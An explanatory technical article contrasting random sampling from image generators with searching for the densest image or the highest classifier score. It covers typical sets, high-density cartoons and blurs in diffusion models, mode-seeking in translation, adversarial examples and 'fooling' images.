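# Sampling from a generative model versus maximizing a learned classifier

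## Generative models, classifiers and what can be asked of each

A generative model learns a probability distribution over some kind of input, such as photographs of faces, and can produce new examples from it. A classifier scores how strongly an input belongs to a category, such as "face". Both learn a good deal about what faces look like from large collections of pictures, so someone could try to get a new picture of a face from either. Drawing a random sample from the generative model gives a realistic face, while searching for the picture that the classifier scores highest usually gives noise or something grotesque.

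### Pictures as points

A computer stores a colour picture as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), each normally a whole number from 0 to 255. The Stanford lecture *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026) uses pictures 32 pixels on a side, which take 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Written in a row, those numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. An 800 × 600 picture needs 1.44 million dimensions. Nobody can visualise such a space, but distance and direction are calculated in it the same way as on a sheet of paper.

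Almost all the pictures in that space are meaningless. Even at 32 × 32 there are 256 to the power 3,072 possible pictures, roughly a 1 followed by 7,400 zeros, and a picture whose numbers are chosen at random looks like the static on an untuned television. *Probabilistic Spatial Interpolation of Sparse Data using Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the space as mostly nonsense with a few clusters of "good images". Distance in this space is also a poor guide to how similar two pictures look to people. Li and colleagues compare a photograph with three altered copies, one with parts blocked out, one shifted by a single pixel and one tinted. All three are equally far from the original.

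A probability density p(x) assigns a number, zero or more, to every point x in the space, with higher numbers where pictures of the relevant kind are more likely. Multiplying the density by the volume of a small region gives the probability that a random picture lands there, so the density is not itself a probability. These probabilities must add up to 1 over the whole space, so more density in one place means less somewhere else. In *Generative AI part 1*, a University of Washington lecture, Krishna and Stoica (2026) illustrate this by asking whether a dog is more likely to sit or stand. A density over pictures of dogs has to determine how likely each pose is, which a model that only recognises dogs does not need to do.

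The requirement that a density add up to 1 also makes it hard to learn. A neural network can easily turn a picture x into a number E(x), and taking exp(E(x)) makes that number positive. The result must then be divided by Z, the total of exp(E(x)) over every possible picture, which nobody can calculate for realistic pictures. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph on image generators and related models, presents this as a central problem behind the many families of generative model.

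### Classifiers, logits and reward models

A classifier computes p(y|x), the probability of the label y given the picture x. It first produces a logit for each category, which can be any real number. It then exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials to get probabilities. In one example from Li and colleagues, the logits are 3.2 for "cat" and 5.1 and −1.7 for two other categories, which give probabilities of about 13%, 87% and 0.1%.

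With only two categories, "face" and "not face", a single logit is enough. It is the logarithm of the odds:

logit(x) = log [ p(face|x) / p(not face|x) ]

A logit of 0 means a probability of 50%, 5 means 99.3% and 10 means 99.995%. Above 10, the probability can barely rise, but the logit can still increase to 100 or 1,000. From here on, a picture's face score means its logit for "face".

A classifier's probabilities also add up to 1, but across the categories for one picture rather than across all pictures. A million different pictures can therefore each have a 99% chance of being a face. Krishna and Stoica warn that the outputs are uninterpretable when a picture shows something outside the list of categories. If the only categories are cat, frog and car, the classifier still assigns probabilities to those three when given a screen full of static.

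Bayes' rule ties the two kinds of model together. Write p(x|face) for the density over pictures of faces alone, and p(x|not face) for the density over everything else. Then

p(face|x) / p(not face|x) = [ p(x|face) / p(x|not face) ] × [ p(face) / p(not face) ]

The last bracket depends only on how common faces are overall, so it is the same for every picture. The face score of an ideal classifier therefore depends on the picture only through the *ratio* of the two densities, not their absolute sizes. A picture can be a million times more likely among faces than among non-faces and still be so unlikely that no camera will ever record it. A real classifier learns an approximation of this ratio from its training pictures, and nothing in training corrects that approximation in parts of the space that contain no training pictures.

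A reward model is built much like a classifier, with human ratings in place of categories. People rate pictures for qualities such as beauty, or choose the better of two, and developers train a network to predict those judgements. They then use the network's output r(x) as the score to raise. The training does not require r(x) to reflect how common a picture is, only how people would rate it.

### How generative models learn a distribution

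Two families of image generator matter most here. The older is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two neural networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The discriminator takes a picture and returns a number D(x) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the picture is a real one from the training set rather than one from the generator. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to raise D on real pictures and lower it on generated ones, and adjusting the generator to raise D on the pictures it makes. Training doesn't involve calculating a probability density, and although a GAN can generate pictures, it cannot directly give the density of a given picture.

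Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Models (part 2)*, a later lecture in the Stanford course, give the formula for the best possible discriminator:

D(x) = p_data(x) / ( p_data(x) + p_G(x) )

Here p_data is the density of real pictures and p_G is the density of generated ones. The discriminator D is a classifier whose categories are "real" and "generated". If the generator became perfect, the two densities would be equal and D would be 1/2 everywhere, so it would hold no information about faces. Actual training is unstable and is not guaranteed to reach this point, but it worked well enough to make GANs the usual choice from about 2016 to 2021.

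Diffusion models, the newer family, learn to remove noise. In the version that Li and colleagues teach, each training example is a blend x_t = (1 − t)x + tz, where x is a real picture, z is pure random noise and t is a random number between 0 and 1. The network receives the blend and t, and predicts z − x, the difference between the noise and the picture. Training reduces the squared error of that prediction. Generating a new picture then means starting from pure noise and applying the network repeatedly, often 50 times. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the central idea as replacing a single jump from noise to data with these small steps. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026), a particle-physics work, describes diffusion models and the closely related flow-matching models as the state of the art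 in image generation.

Predicting the noise is equivalent to estimating the density gradient, the gradient of log p(x), which at any noisy picture points in the direction where the log density of noisy pictures rises fastest. Working with the gradient avoids the need to compute the intractable total Z. Since log p(x) = E(x) − log Z, and Z is the same for every picture, log Z drops out of the gradient. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (Chen, 2026) describes how generation combines these gradients with random noise. Because of this noise, generation does not amount to climbing to the densest picture.

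It helps to have a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The standard one is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler). To get the KL divergence of P from Q, draw samples x from P and average the logarithm of the density ratio:

KL(P‖Q) = average over x from P of log [ p(x) / q(x) ]

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. Suppose Q is the standard bell curve N(0,1), with mean 0 and variance 1, and P is the same curve moved one unit to the right, N(1,1). The logarithm of the ratio is x − ½. Samples from P average 1, so the divergence is 1 − ½ = 0.5 nats. The general formula in Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, gives the same figure. It gives 2 nats for a shift of two units, because the divergence grows with the square of the shift. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

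KL(P‖Q) depends on the order of P and Q. It is infinite if P produces things to which Q gives no probability, while KL(Q‖P) may still be finite. Many generative models learn by lowering KL(data‖model), which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* shows is equivalent to making the training data as probable as possible under the model. If the data included faces with beards and the model gave all such faces zero density, this divergence would be infinite. Training therefore pushes the model to cover everything in the data, including the parts nobody thought to list.

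### Three requests

"Give me a face" can mean at least three different things to someone holding these models, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing:

- Draw a sample from p(x|face).
- Find the x where the density p(x|face) is highest. This point is the mode of the distribution.
- Find the x with the highest face score. This is maximizing, or taking the argmax.

Sampling gives a different picture every time. Each kind of face appears about as often as it does in the distribution, so some have glasses, some are badly lit and very few are remarkable. A typical sample is a picture of the kind that random draws almost always give.

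The mode, by contrast, is one fixed picture, and it need not look like a typical sample. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) steered diffusion models towards pictures of unusually high density. Depending on how much noise was present when the steering began, they got blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures. These had a higher density under the models than ordinary, realistic samples, although the training data contained no cartoons.

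Maximizing the face score uses p(face|x), which is a different function from p(x|face) despite the similar notation. The maximization doesn't require x to be an input that ever occurs, so the result can be a degenerate input that scores very high but that a person would not recognise as a face. The same phrase can therefore lead to an ordinary portrait, a blurry cartoon or a patch of coloured noise, even when every model works as designed.

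Faces are too complicated to check any of this by hand, so a much smaller example is useful. Let each "picture" be a single number x. Faces follow the bell curve N(+2,1) and everything else follows N(−2,1). The two classes are equally common, and both have variance 1. About 95% of each class lies within two units of its centre, so the classes overlap only slightly, around zero. The overall density p(x) is the average of the two curves, p(x|face) is the curve centred at +2, and the face score is the logit that Bayes' rule gives for the face class.

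The difference between these requests mattered in a dispute about the dangers of advanced AI. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) used realistic generated faces as evidence that machine learning can pick up complex concepts without leaving out something essential. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that the most face-like image would not look human.

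## Drawing samples, and why the most probable image is not a typical one

The faces in Grace's essay were drawn at random from StyleGAN, a line of GANs from Nvidia, rather than found by searching for an especially face-like picture.

### From random numbers to a face

StyleGAN2 (2020) starts with a latent vector, z, of 512 random numbers drawn independently from the standard bell curve. The generator rescales z to a fixed length, and a small eight-layer network turns it into a second list of 512 numbers. A larger network then builds the picture, starting from a 4 × 4 grid that is the same for every face and doubling the resolution until it reaches 1024 × 1024. At each size, the second list controls which features appear. The small grids mostly determine the pose and the shape of the face, and the large ones determine colour and skin texture. A little noise added at each size moves details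 such as single hairs.

The generator produces one picture in a single pass, without scoring it or comparing it with alternatives. The discriminator, which helped train the generator, is not used at this stage.

A diffusion model needs many passes. Its training pictures are mixtures of a real picture x_0 and pure noise ε, in general x_t = α_t x_0 + σ_t ε, where the noise level t runs from 0 to a maximum T. (The blend in the Stanford lecture is the case α_t = 1 − t and σ_t = t.) Write p_t for the density of pictures at noise level t. To generate a picture, the sampler starts with pure noise and follows this equation from T back to 0, in the form that Karczewski and colleagues give:

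dx = [ f(t) x − g(t)² ∇log p_t(x) ] dt + g(t) dW

Time runs backwards, so dt is negative and the signs inside the brackets flip. The equation has three terms:

- f(t) x rescales the picture. In many models the mixing shrinks the real picture as it adds noise, and this term undoes the shrinking.
- g(t)² ∇log p_t(x) moves the picture along the density gradient. The factor g(t)² sets the size of the move.
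- g(t) dW adds a small amount of fresh random noise.

The density gradient equals (α_t m(x) − x) / σ_t², where m(x) is the average of all the clean pictures that could lie beneath the noisy picture x, weighted by how likely each one is. At a high noise level, thousands of different faces could lie beneath the noise, so m(x) is a blur. Each step moves x slightly towards that average and adds some new noise. Fewer faces then remain possible and the average sharpens, until only one face is left. Which face that is depends on the random numbers drawn along the way.

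The second term follows the density gradient, but the sampler does not climb to the peak of the density, as a toy case shows. Suppose the clean "pictures" follow a standard Gaussian, and choose α_t and σ_t so that the mixtures do too at every noise level. The density gradient at x is then −x, which points to the centre. The gradient term pulls every point inwards, the fresh noise scatters the points outwards, and on average the two balance. A common variant of the sampler leaves out the fresh noise and halves the gradient term. In the toy case, the remaining terms then cancel exactly and every point stays where it started, which is correct because the starting noise already has the right distribution. Removing the noise but keeping the full gradient makes every point slide towards the centre, so this third recipe climbs the density and no longer samples from it.

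### Why sampling seldom runs into a model's mistakes

Suppose the probabilities that a model's distribution q and the true distribution p assign to any set of pictures differ by at most δ. Let B be the set of pictures that nobody would accept as a photograph of a face. Real photographs of faces never fall in B, so a draw from q falls in B with probability at most δ. If δ is 0.001, at most one draw in a thousand is a failure on average, however strange the failures are.

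The same δ does not guarantee that the densest point lies outside B. The model could concentrate its misplaced 0.001 of probability in a region so small that the density there is higher than anywhere else. The mode would then lie in B, even though 999 draws in 1,000 look fine. Searching for the highest face score has the same weakness, because the search can end up in a single badly scored region anywhere in the space.

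Nobody can measure δ for a real image generator, but it is surely not zero. A diffusion model also feeds each step's output into the next, so small errors can build up. However, the sampler reaches those errors only by chance, because no step in either procedure compares images and moves towards the ones the model is most wrong about.

### How real the samples look

People are bad at spotting StyleGAN faces. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, showed volunteers single faces, half of them photographs and half from StyleGAN3, and asked which were real. Ordinary participants recruited online caught 31% of the generated faces, while guessing would have caught 50%. They did worse than chance even after the researchers corrected for a tendency to answer "real". "Super-recognizers", people with exceptional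 memory for faces, caught 41%. Five minutes of instruction about typical flaws raised the figures to 51% and 64% in new groups of participants. However, the researchers had picked faces without hats, glasses or hands in the way, which excluded some of the things the generator draws badly.

Newer generators have not consistently continued this trend. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 people on five generators. Before any training, participants who judged one picture at a time were right about 57% of the time with StyleGAN2, 65% with StyleGAN3, 78% with GPT-5's image generator and 89% with Stable Diffusion 3.5. These figures include correct answers on real photographs, so they are not comparable with the 31% above. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, found an average accuracy of 85.2% among 1,664 people who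 saw portraits made in July 2025 with ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, which used pictures of celebrities made with ChatGPT, suggests that famous faces may be an exception.

The newer pictures are recognizable as generated mostly by their polish. Guo and colleagues inspected 100 pictures from each generator and marked more than half of those from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5 as too perfect and idealized. Developers of commercial image systems usually add guidance, an extra push towards the prompt, and often tune the model on human preferences, so the polish may come from these changes rather than from plain sampling.

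The GANs fail in more local ways. In more than half of the StyleGAN2 pictures with earrings, the left and right earrings did not match, and the same was true of the two sides of eyeglasses. Hair ran into skin, and some faces had the wrong number of teeth. Each part looks plausible by itself, but the errors are in how the parts fit together.

There is also a subtler bias towards the average. In *Too good to be true*, Dunn, White and colleagues measured faces with neural networks built for recognising identity and found that generated faces sat closer to the centre than real ones. This bias may be specific to GANs. Participants in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* rated faces from diffusion models as slightly more distinctive than real ones.

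A sampler can also fail by copying its training pictures, and a test of realism would not catch this because the copies are nearly photographs. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) counts a generated picture as memorized if its distance to the nearest training picture is less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. Its central claim is that diffusion models first memorize the likelier training pictures, those with common combinations of attributes.

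### The densest point of a large Gaussian

The mode of a model's distribution, its densest point, can be useless even when the model makes no mistakes. A 256 × 256 colour picture consists of 196,608 numbers. If each number is drawn independently from the standard bell curve, with 0 standing for mid-grey, the mode is a plain grey square. But a random draw looks like television static and will practically never come close to that square.

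The squared distance of a draw from the centre is the sum of 196,608 squares, each averaging 1. The distance is therefore about √196,608, or 443, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Fewer than one draw in a million comes within 440 of the centre. But the density at the centre is exp(98,304) times the density at a typical draw, a factor of roughly 1 followed by 42,700 zeros.

Both facts hold because there is far more volume at larger radii. The volume of a thin shell of radius r grows as r to the power 196,607, while the density falls as exp(−r²/2). Their product peaks at a radius of 443. Statisticians call the region where nearly all draws land the *typical set*, and the mode is far outside it.

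This affects diffusion models in practice, because they start from this kind of noise. *StressDream* (2026), a paper on video generators that simulate a robot's surroundings, reports that people in the generated videos turned blurry or changed into vehicles when the starting noise had a high density but lay outside the typical set.

A similar effect applies to real pictures, although they are not Gaussian noise. Suppose a collection contains pictures of 1,000 pixels each. One picture in a hundred is a plain card in one of 256 equally common shades. The other 99 show gravel, in which each pixel independently takes one of ten equally likely values. The probability of a particular plain card is 0.01/256, or about 1 in 25,600, while that of a particular picture of gravel is 0.99 divided by 10 to the power 1,000. Each plain card is therefore vastly more probable than any picture of gravel, yet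 99 draws in 100 show gravel. Each detailed picture is improbable because the total probability of such pictures is divided among a huge number of variants.

### What lies at the dense points of image models

Karczewski and colleagues looked for such points in trained diffusion models. They took a half-finished sample x_t, still partly noise, and asked for the most probable clean picture beneath it. To find it they derived an equation for y_s, the most probable picture at each lower noise level s:

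dy/ds = f(s) y − g(s)² ∇log p_s(y) − ½ g(s)² A⁻¹ ∇Δlog p_s(y)

The first two terms are the same as in the ordinary sampler, but the fresh noise is gone and the last term is new. Δlog p_s is the sum of the second derivatives of the log density over all dimensions, which measures its total curvature, so ∇Δlog p_s points in the direction in which the curvature increases fastest. The matrix A contains the second derivatives, with a constant that depends on the two noise levels subtracted from the diagonal. Its inverse converts the change in curvature into a shift of the peak.

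If the most probable picture changes smoothly as the noise falls, this equation follows it exactly. But the change can be abrupt, as in a one-dimensional density with three bumps, where the highest peak switches suddenly from one bump to another. The equation also requires a lot of computation. For pictures of 256 × 256 pixels, one step would take about 400,000 times as much computation as one estimate of the density gradient.

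They therefore dropped the last term, which is zero anyway for Gaussian data because the curvature of a Gaussian's log density is the same everywhere. In practice, they sample normally down to a chosen noise level, then follow the full density gradient without adding fresh noise. The same procedure sent every point to the centre in the toy case. On real pictures it is not guaranteed to find the mode, but it reaches pictures with much higher density than sampling does. Using a model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, they compared the result with 512 ordinary completions of the same noisy picture at several noise levels, and none of those completions had a higher density.

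Switching at a high noise level produced the blank images, switching at a moderate level produced the cartoons, and switching at a low level produced the blurry pictures. The team found similar results with Stable Diffusion 2.1, even when every prompt began with "A photo of". The average negative log densities for three other models, in bits per number, are given below. A lower value means a higher density.

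| Training pictures | Ordinary samples | Switch at higher noise | Switch at lower noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (FFHQ, 256 × 256) | 1.01 | −2.58 | −4.01 |
| Churches (256 × 256) | 0.77 | −0.66 | −1.15 |
| ImageNet (64 × 64) | 3.16 | −2.74 | −2.10 |

For faces, the gap between 1.01 and −4.01 is about 5 bits for each of 196,608 numbers. The model therefore gives the blurry pictures a higher probability density than ordinary samples, by a factor of 2 to the power of nearly a million. The model's true mode must have at least as high a density as the blurry pictures.

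Blurring a real photograph had a similar effect. The team applied seven levels of blur (including none) to 192 test photographs of faces and found that blur always raised the density. Across all 1,344 pictures, the log density had a correlation of −97% with PNG file size, a measure of the information in a picture, so pictures that compress to smaller files tend to have higher densities. The correlation is lower for ordinary pictures, though still strong, because six sevenths of the pictures in this test were artificially blurred, some of them heavily, which widened the range of the data.

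### Is it the photographs or the network?

The plain cards and gravel suggest that even a perfect model would give simple pictures high densities. Real collections contain some evidence of this. In *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026), a plot of log probabilities for 50,000 ImageNet test pictures has a separate bump at the high end, which comes from greyscale photographs. These have far fewer ways to vary because the three colour values of each pixel are equal. The effect also appears in other kinds of data. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) trained a model on recordings of brain activity, and the segments with the highest likelihood were completely flat.

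But part of the preference seems to come from the networks. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, sorted the CIFAR-10 test pictures by the density that various networks gave them. A diffusion model and PixelCNN++, which predicts a picture pixel by pixel, work very differently, but their rankings had a correlation of 0.89. Both gave smooth pictures the highest density and busy ones the lowest. The correlation between density and simplicity, measured by JPEG file size, was 0.76 for the diffusion model and 0.90 for PixelCNN++. DINOv2 did not fit the pattern, and the researchers attribute this to its training on much larger pictures.

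Then they retrained two of the networks on a single picture, the one with the lowest density in the whole training set. If the networks were only learning which pictures are common, the ranking should have changed greatly. It barely changed for iGPT, another pixel-by-pixel model, whose new rankings had correlations of 0.94 and 0.96 with the original. For Glow, a model built from reversible steps, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.89. Networks trained only on one busy picture still gave higher densities to simple pictures. So a cartoon's high density under a model is poor evidence that cartoons are common in the data, or even that a perfect model would rank them as highly.

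Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2025), in *Devil is in the Details*, turned the effect into a control for detail. Their method lets a user choose how dense a picture should be relative to ordinary samples, for example at the 99th percentile. It modifies the noise-free sampler, the variant with half the gradient, by multiplying the gradient term by

η = 1 + √(2D) Φ⁻¹(q) / ‖σ_t ∇log p_t(x)‖²

where D is the number of dimensions, q is the chosen percentile, and Φ⁻¹(q) expresses it in standard deviations (2.33 for the 99th). Early in sampling the denominator is close to D. For a 256 × 256 picture, η is then about 1.007. The crude high-density sampler of the earlier paper uses the full gradient without noise, which amounts to η = 2. A change of less than 1% is enough to reach the dense end of the typical range, and doubling the term leads to cartoons.

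Within the typical range of probability density, images with higher density are smoother and those with lower density have richer texture. Images far below that range lose their coherent structure. Good images therefore lie in a band of densities, with worse images above and below it, and a sampler stays in that band without anyone having to specify where it is.

### Probable text and distilled scenes

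Machine translation researchers had run into the same problem earlier. In 2019, Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne devised a search guaranteed to find the most probable translation under a neural model. For more than half of the test sentences, that translation was the empty string. Translation systems had until then used approximate searches, and it was natural to assume that a better search would give better translations.

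Suppose a translation model gives a probability of 2% to stopping before the first word, and 80% to each word of a good 20-word translation. The whole translation then has a probability of 0.8 to the power 20, or about 1.2%. Other good translations share the rest. A random draw is non-empty 98% of the time, but the empty output is still the single most probable one.

Also in 2019, Ari Holtzman and colleagues studied longer texts from GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year. Searching for high-probability continuations produced bland text that repeated the same phrases in loops. Their remedy, nucleus sampling, draws each word at random from the smallest set of candidates whose combined probability reaches, say, 95%. This general kind of random sampling became standard for chatbots. Always taking the most likely word can still work well when a question has only one right answer, as in arithmetic,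 because a typical draw and the mode are then the same. Lu and colleagues mention repetitive, nearly meaningless strings with high likelihood as the textual counterpart of their smooth pictures, so the pattern persists.

DreamFusion, which Ben Poole and colleagues at Google and Berkeley published in 2022, addressed a version of the problem for 3D objects. There was no large collection of 3D models to learn from, so they used an image generator. Their program renders a 3D scene from a random angle, adds noise to the rendering, and uses a diffusion model to predict the noise. The difference between the predicted and actual noise shows how to change the rendering, and hence the scene. After thousands of corrections, the scene looks right from all sides. The technique is called score distillation because "score" is the older name for the density gradient.

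Unlike sampling, this process repeatedly adjusts one object to suit the diffusion model. Poole's team noted the resulting oversaturated colours, overly smooth surfaces and similar objects from different random starts. These faults were partly due to their use of far stronger guidance than is usual for pictures. In 2023 a follow-up, ProlificDreamer, replaced the single scene with a distribution over scenes. It used a second network to estimate the density gradient of the current renderings, then subtracted that gradient from the diffusion model's. The updates therefore stop when the renderings match the model's distribution, rather than when they reach a peak in its density. Texture and variety improved, at guidance strengths close to those of normal image generation. Later researchers used much the same correction to compress slow diffusion models into single-step generators.

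### The face at the zero latent

One reply to Soares was that anyone can look at the most probable face by setting all the random inputs of a GAN or diffusion model to zero, the densest point of the Gaussian they are drawn from. With StyleGAN2, this produces an ordinary human face.

The face does look ordinary, but it is not the most probable face, because density depends on the coordinates. If a generator turns each latent z into a different picture x, and the two have the same number of dimensions, the densities are related by

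log p(x) = log p(z) − log |det ∂x/∂z|

Lu and colleagues use the same formula, written in the other direction. The determinant measures how much the generator stretches a small region around z. Where the generator stretches the region a lot, the same probability spreads over a larger volume, so the density falls.

The effect appears even in one dimension. Let z follow a standard normal distribution and let x = exp(z). The density of z is highest at 0, which corresponds to x = 1, but the density of x is highest at exp(−1), or about 0.37. If x were the brightness of a pixel, the most probable brightness would depend on whether the camera stored brightness or its logarithm. Sampling doesn't depend on this choice, because drawing z and converting it to x gives exactly the same distribution of brightness as drawing x directly.

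The claim is even harder to defend for StyleGAN2. With the small noise inputs held fixed, the generator turns the 512 numbers in z into more than three million pixel values, so its faces form a thin surface with no volume in the space of pictures. They therefore have no ordinary pixel density to maximize. The generator also begins by rescaling z to a fixed length, so only the direction of z matters (except extremely close to zero). Since all directions are equally likely, the density of z gives no reason to call one face more probable than another. Random draws of z lie about 22.6 from the centre, and training practically never supplied the zero vector, which has no direction.

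It probably gives a normal face because it lands near the middle of the inputs the later layers received in training. StyleGAN's users get a similarly unremarkable face by averaging many of the intermediate lists of 512 numbers, and they often move samples towards that average, which improves quality but reduces variety.

Diffusion models do not support the claim even on appearance. Karczewski and colleagues found that shrinking the starting noise towards zero before running the noise-free sampler preserves a picture's general content but removes detail. A small move towards zero also raised the density of the finished picture for 97% of the starting points they tested with a CIFAR-10 model, and for all of those tested with EDM2, a larger model trained on ImageNet. Latent density and picture density do tend to rise together here, but the picture becomes smoother, closer to the blurs and blanks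 of the high-density sampler.

Soares's remark was about the most face-like image, the one with the highest face score rather than the highest density. Changing coordinates multiplies both densities in the face score's ratio by the same factor, which cancels, so the same image scores highest in any coordinates.

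## What comes out when a classifier's score is maximized

Nobody can score every possible picture, so a search for the highest-scoring one has to start from some picture and improve it step by step. The standard method is activation maximization. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) uses it to make images that produce a strong response in a chosen artificial neuron anywhere in a network. When the goal is a high face score, that neuron is the classifier's output for "face".

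The usual recipe, which *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) also describes, runs as follows:

1. Start with a picture of random noise or plain grey.
2. Run it through the classifier to get its score.
3. Calculate the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels. This gives one number for each pixel value, which is how fast the score would change if that value increased.
4. Move every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the score.
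5. Bring any value that has left the allowed range back to its limit, and return to step 2.

Each round replaces the picture x with clip(x + α∇s(x)), where s is the score and α is the step size. The network's weights stay fixed. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains that training uses the same kind of gradient to adjust the weights instead of the pictures. A few hundred steps take seconds on a modern graphics card. The search usually stops at a nearby peak or at a preset score, so the pictures in the experiments below may score lower than the true maximum.

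### Maximizing a perfect classifier

In the one-dimensional example from earlier, with faces centred at +2 and everything else at −2, Bayes' rule gives the face score:

logit(x) = ½ [ (x + 2)² − (x − 2)² ] = 4x

No classifier can do better, but 4x has no maximum. Its gradient is 4 everywhere, so with a step size of 0.1 each step increases x by 0.4. A search that starts at 0 reaches the centre of the face class, x = 2, after five steps, then continues past it and reaches x = 10 after 25 steps.

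| x | Face score | Probability of "face" | Face density, relative to its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.14 |
| 2 | 8 | 99.97% | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 99.99999% | 0.14 |
| 10 | 40 | almost exactly 100% | e^−32, about 1 in 80 trillion |

The score at x = 10 is still correct. Faces almost never occur there, but non-faces are even rarer, so an input at that point would almost certainly be a face.

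This runaway cannot explain all the odd results, because many experiments stop at a probability of 99.99%. In the example, the search reaches that level at x = 2.3, which is an ordinary face. But real pictures consist of many numbers, and the example uses only one. If every "picture" also has a second number v that follows N(0,1) in both classes, v doesn't affect the ratio of the densities, so the face score is still 4x. A search that starts at x = 0 and v = 50 then stops at x = 2.3 and v = 50, with a probability of 99.99%, although v is practically never near 50 in either class.

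Photographs of all kinds share a huge number of properties. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, for instance. A classifier that only has to sort photographs can ignore these properties, and if it does, a search that starts from noise can raise its score without producing them. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) make the same point about real networks, which learn to distinguish kinds of objects from each other but not necessarily from arbitrary non-objects.

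The result therefore depends heavily on what the other class contains. If non-faces are spread much more widely, following N(0,25), the face score peaks at x = 2.08, close to the centre of the face class, because an input far out in any direction is now more likely to be a non-face. Similarly, if non-faces were spread almost evenly over all possible inputs, including static, a perfect classifier's highest score would lie near the mode of the face density, and the runaway problem would not arise. That mode is probably a smooth or blurry face, for the reasons in the previous section.

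Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a similar runaway happens in a large family of real networks. ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. A ReLU network therefore divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit changes at a constant rate. If all the numbers in almost any input are multiplied by a growing factor, the input eventually stays in one region, the gaps between the logits keep growing, and the probability of one class approaches 100%.

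The theorem doesn't apply directly to pictures, because pixel values have an upper limit. It also doesn't hold for some kinds of classifier, such as radial basis function networks, which score an input by its distance from stored examples and have low confidence far from their training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) gives ReLU networks a similar safeguard by adding an extra class that gets most of the probability far from the training data.

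### Learned errors and adversarial examples

A real classifier only approximates the density ratio, and a search for high scores tends to find inputs where the approximation is too high. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for people to notice could make a network misclassify a photograph. Photographs altered in this way are called adversarial examples, and the algorithm above produces them if it starts from a photograph and can change each pixel value only slightly.

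Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained how such tiny changes can add up. Suppose the score is roughly linear near a given picture, with n pixel values and weights of average size m. Now change every value by ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. The score rises by

ε × m × n

A 224 × 224 colour picture has n = 150,528. With m = 0.01 and ε = 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale, the score rises by 5.9, which multiplies the odds of "face" by about 365. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically alter the score by ε × m × √n, or 0.015. A network can therefore classify noisy photographs well and still have adversarial examples close to every photograph.

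Very thorough testing can also miss such errors. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues in which a network learned to separate points on two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, in a high-dimensional space. It made no errors on 10 million random points. Yet its boundary had the wrong shape and cut through the spheres in places, so it misclassified some points on them.

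Some of this may not be error. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks pick up fine patterns that people overlook but that do predict the category. They slightly altered photographs until a network gave them the wrong label, then trained a new network on the altered photographs with those wrong labels. The new network did well on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. If they are right, a search can fill a noise image with patterns that indicate a face in photographs, without producing a face.

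### The early experiments

Dumitru Erhan and colleagues described activation maximization in 2009, and Karen Simonyan and colleagues applied it to a large photograph classifier in 2013. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) is the best-known demonstration that the method can go wrong. It used AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories.

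Most of the images in "Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" came from an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of images and keeps the highest scorer for each category. In one version, every pixel could change independently. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was only 21.59%, but for 45 categories the algorithm had found static that AlexNet classified with at least 99% confidence. In the other version, a small network calculated each pixel's colour from its position, which favoured regular patterns with symmetry and repetition. The median confidence reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for real photographs. Most of these patterns were unrecognizable to a person who did not know the category.

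People who knew the label could often see how the image related to it. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on a white background. Many images repeated one element, and removing some of the copies usually lowered the classifier's confidence a little. This fits the 4x example, in which more of a distinguishing feature always raises the score, even beyond the amount found in real objects. The team had hoped for recognizable pictures, and some came close enough that the team entered them in a selective competition at the University of Wyoming Art Museum, which accepted and displayed them.

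Nguyen and colleagues also tried gradient ascent, starting from the average ImageNet picture with a little noise and stopping when the classifier reached 99.99% confidence. These images were mostly unrecognizable too. Simonyan's team had obtained visible dog faces and fox ears by penalizing extreme pixel values, which is one of several constraints that can make the results of maximization recognizable.

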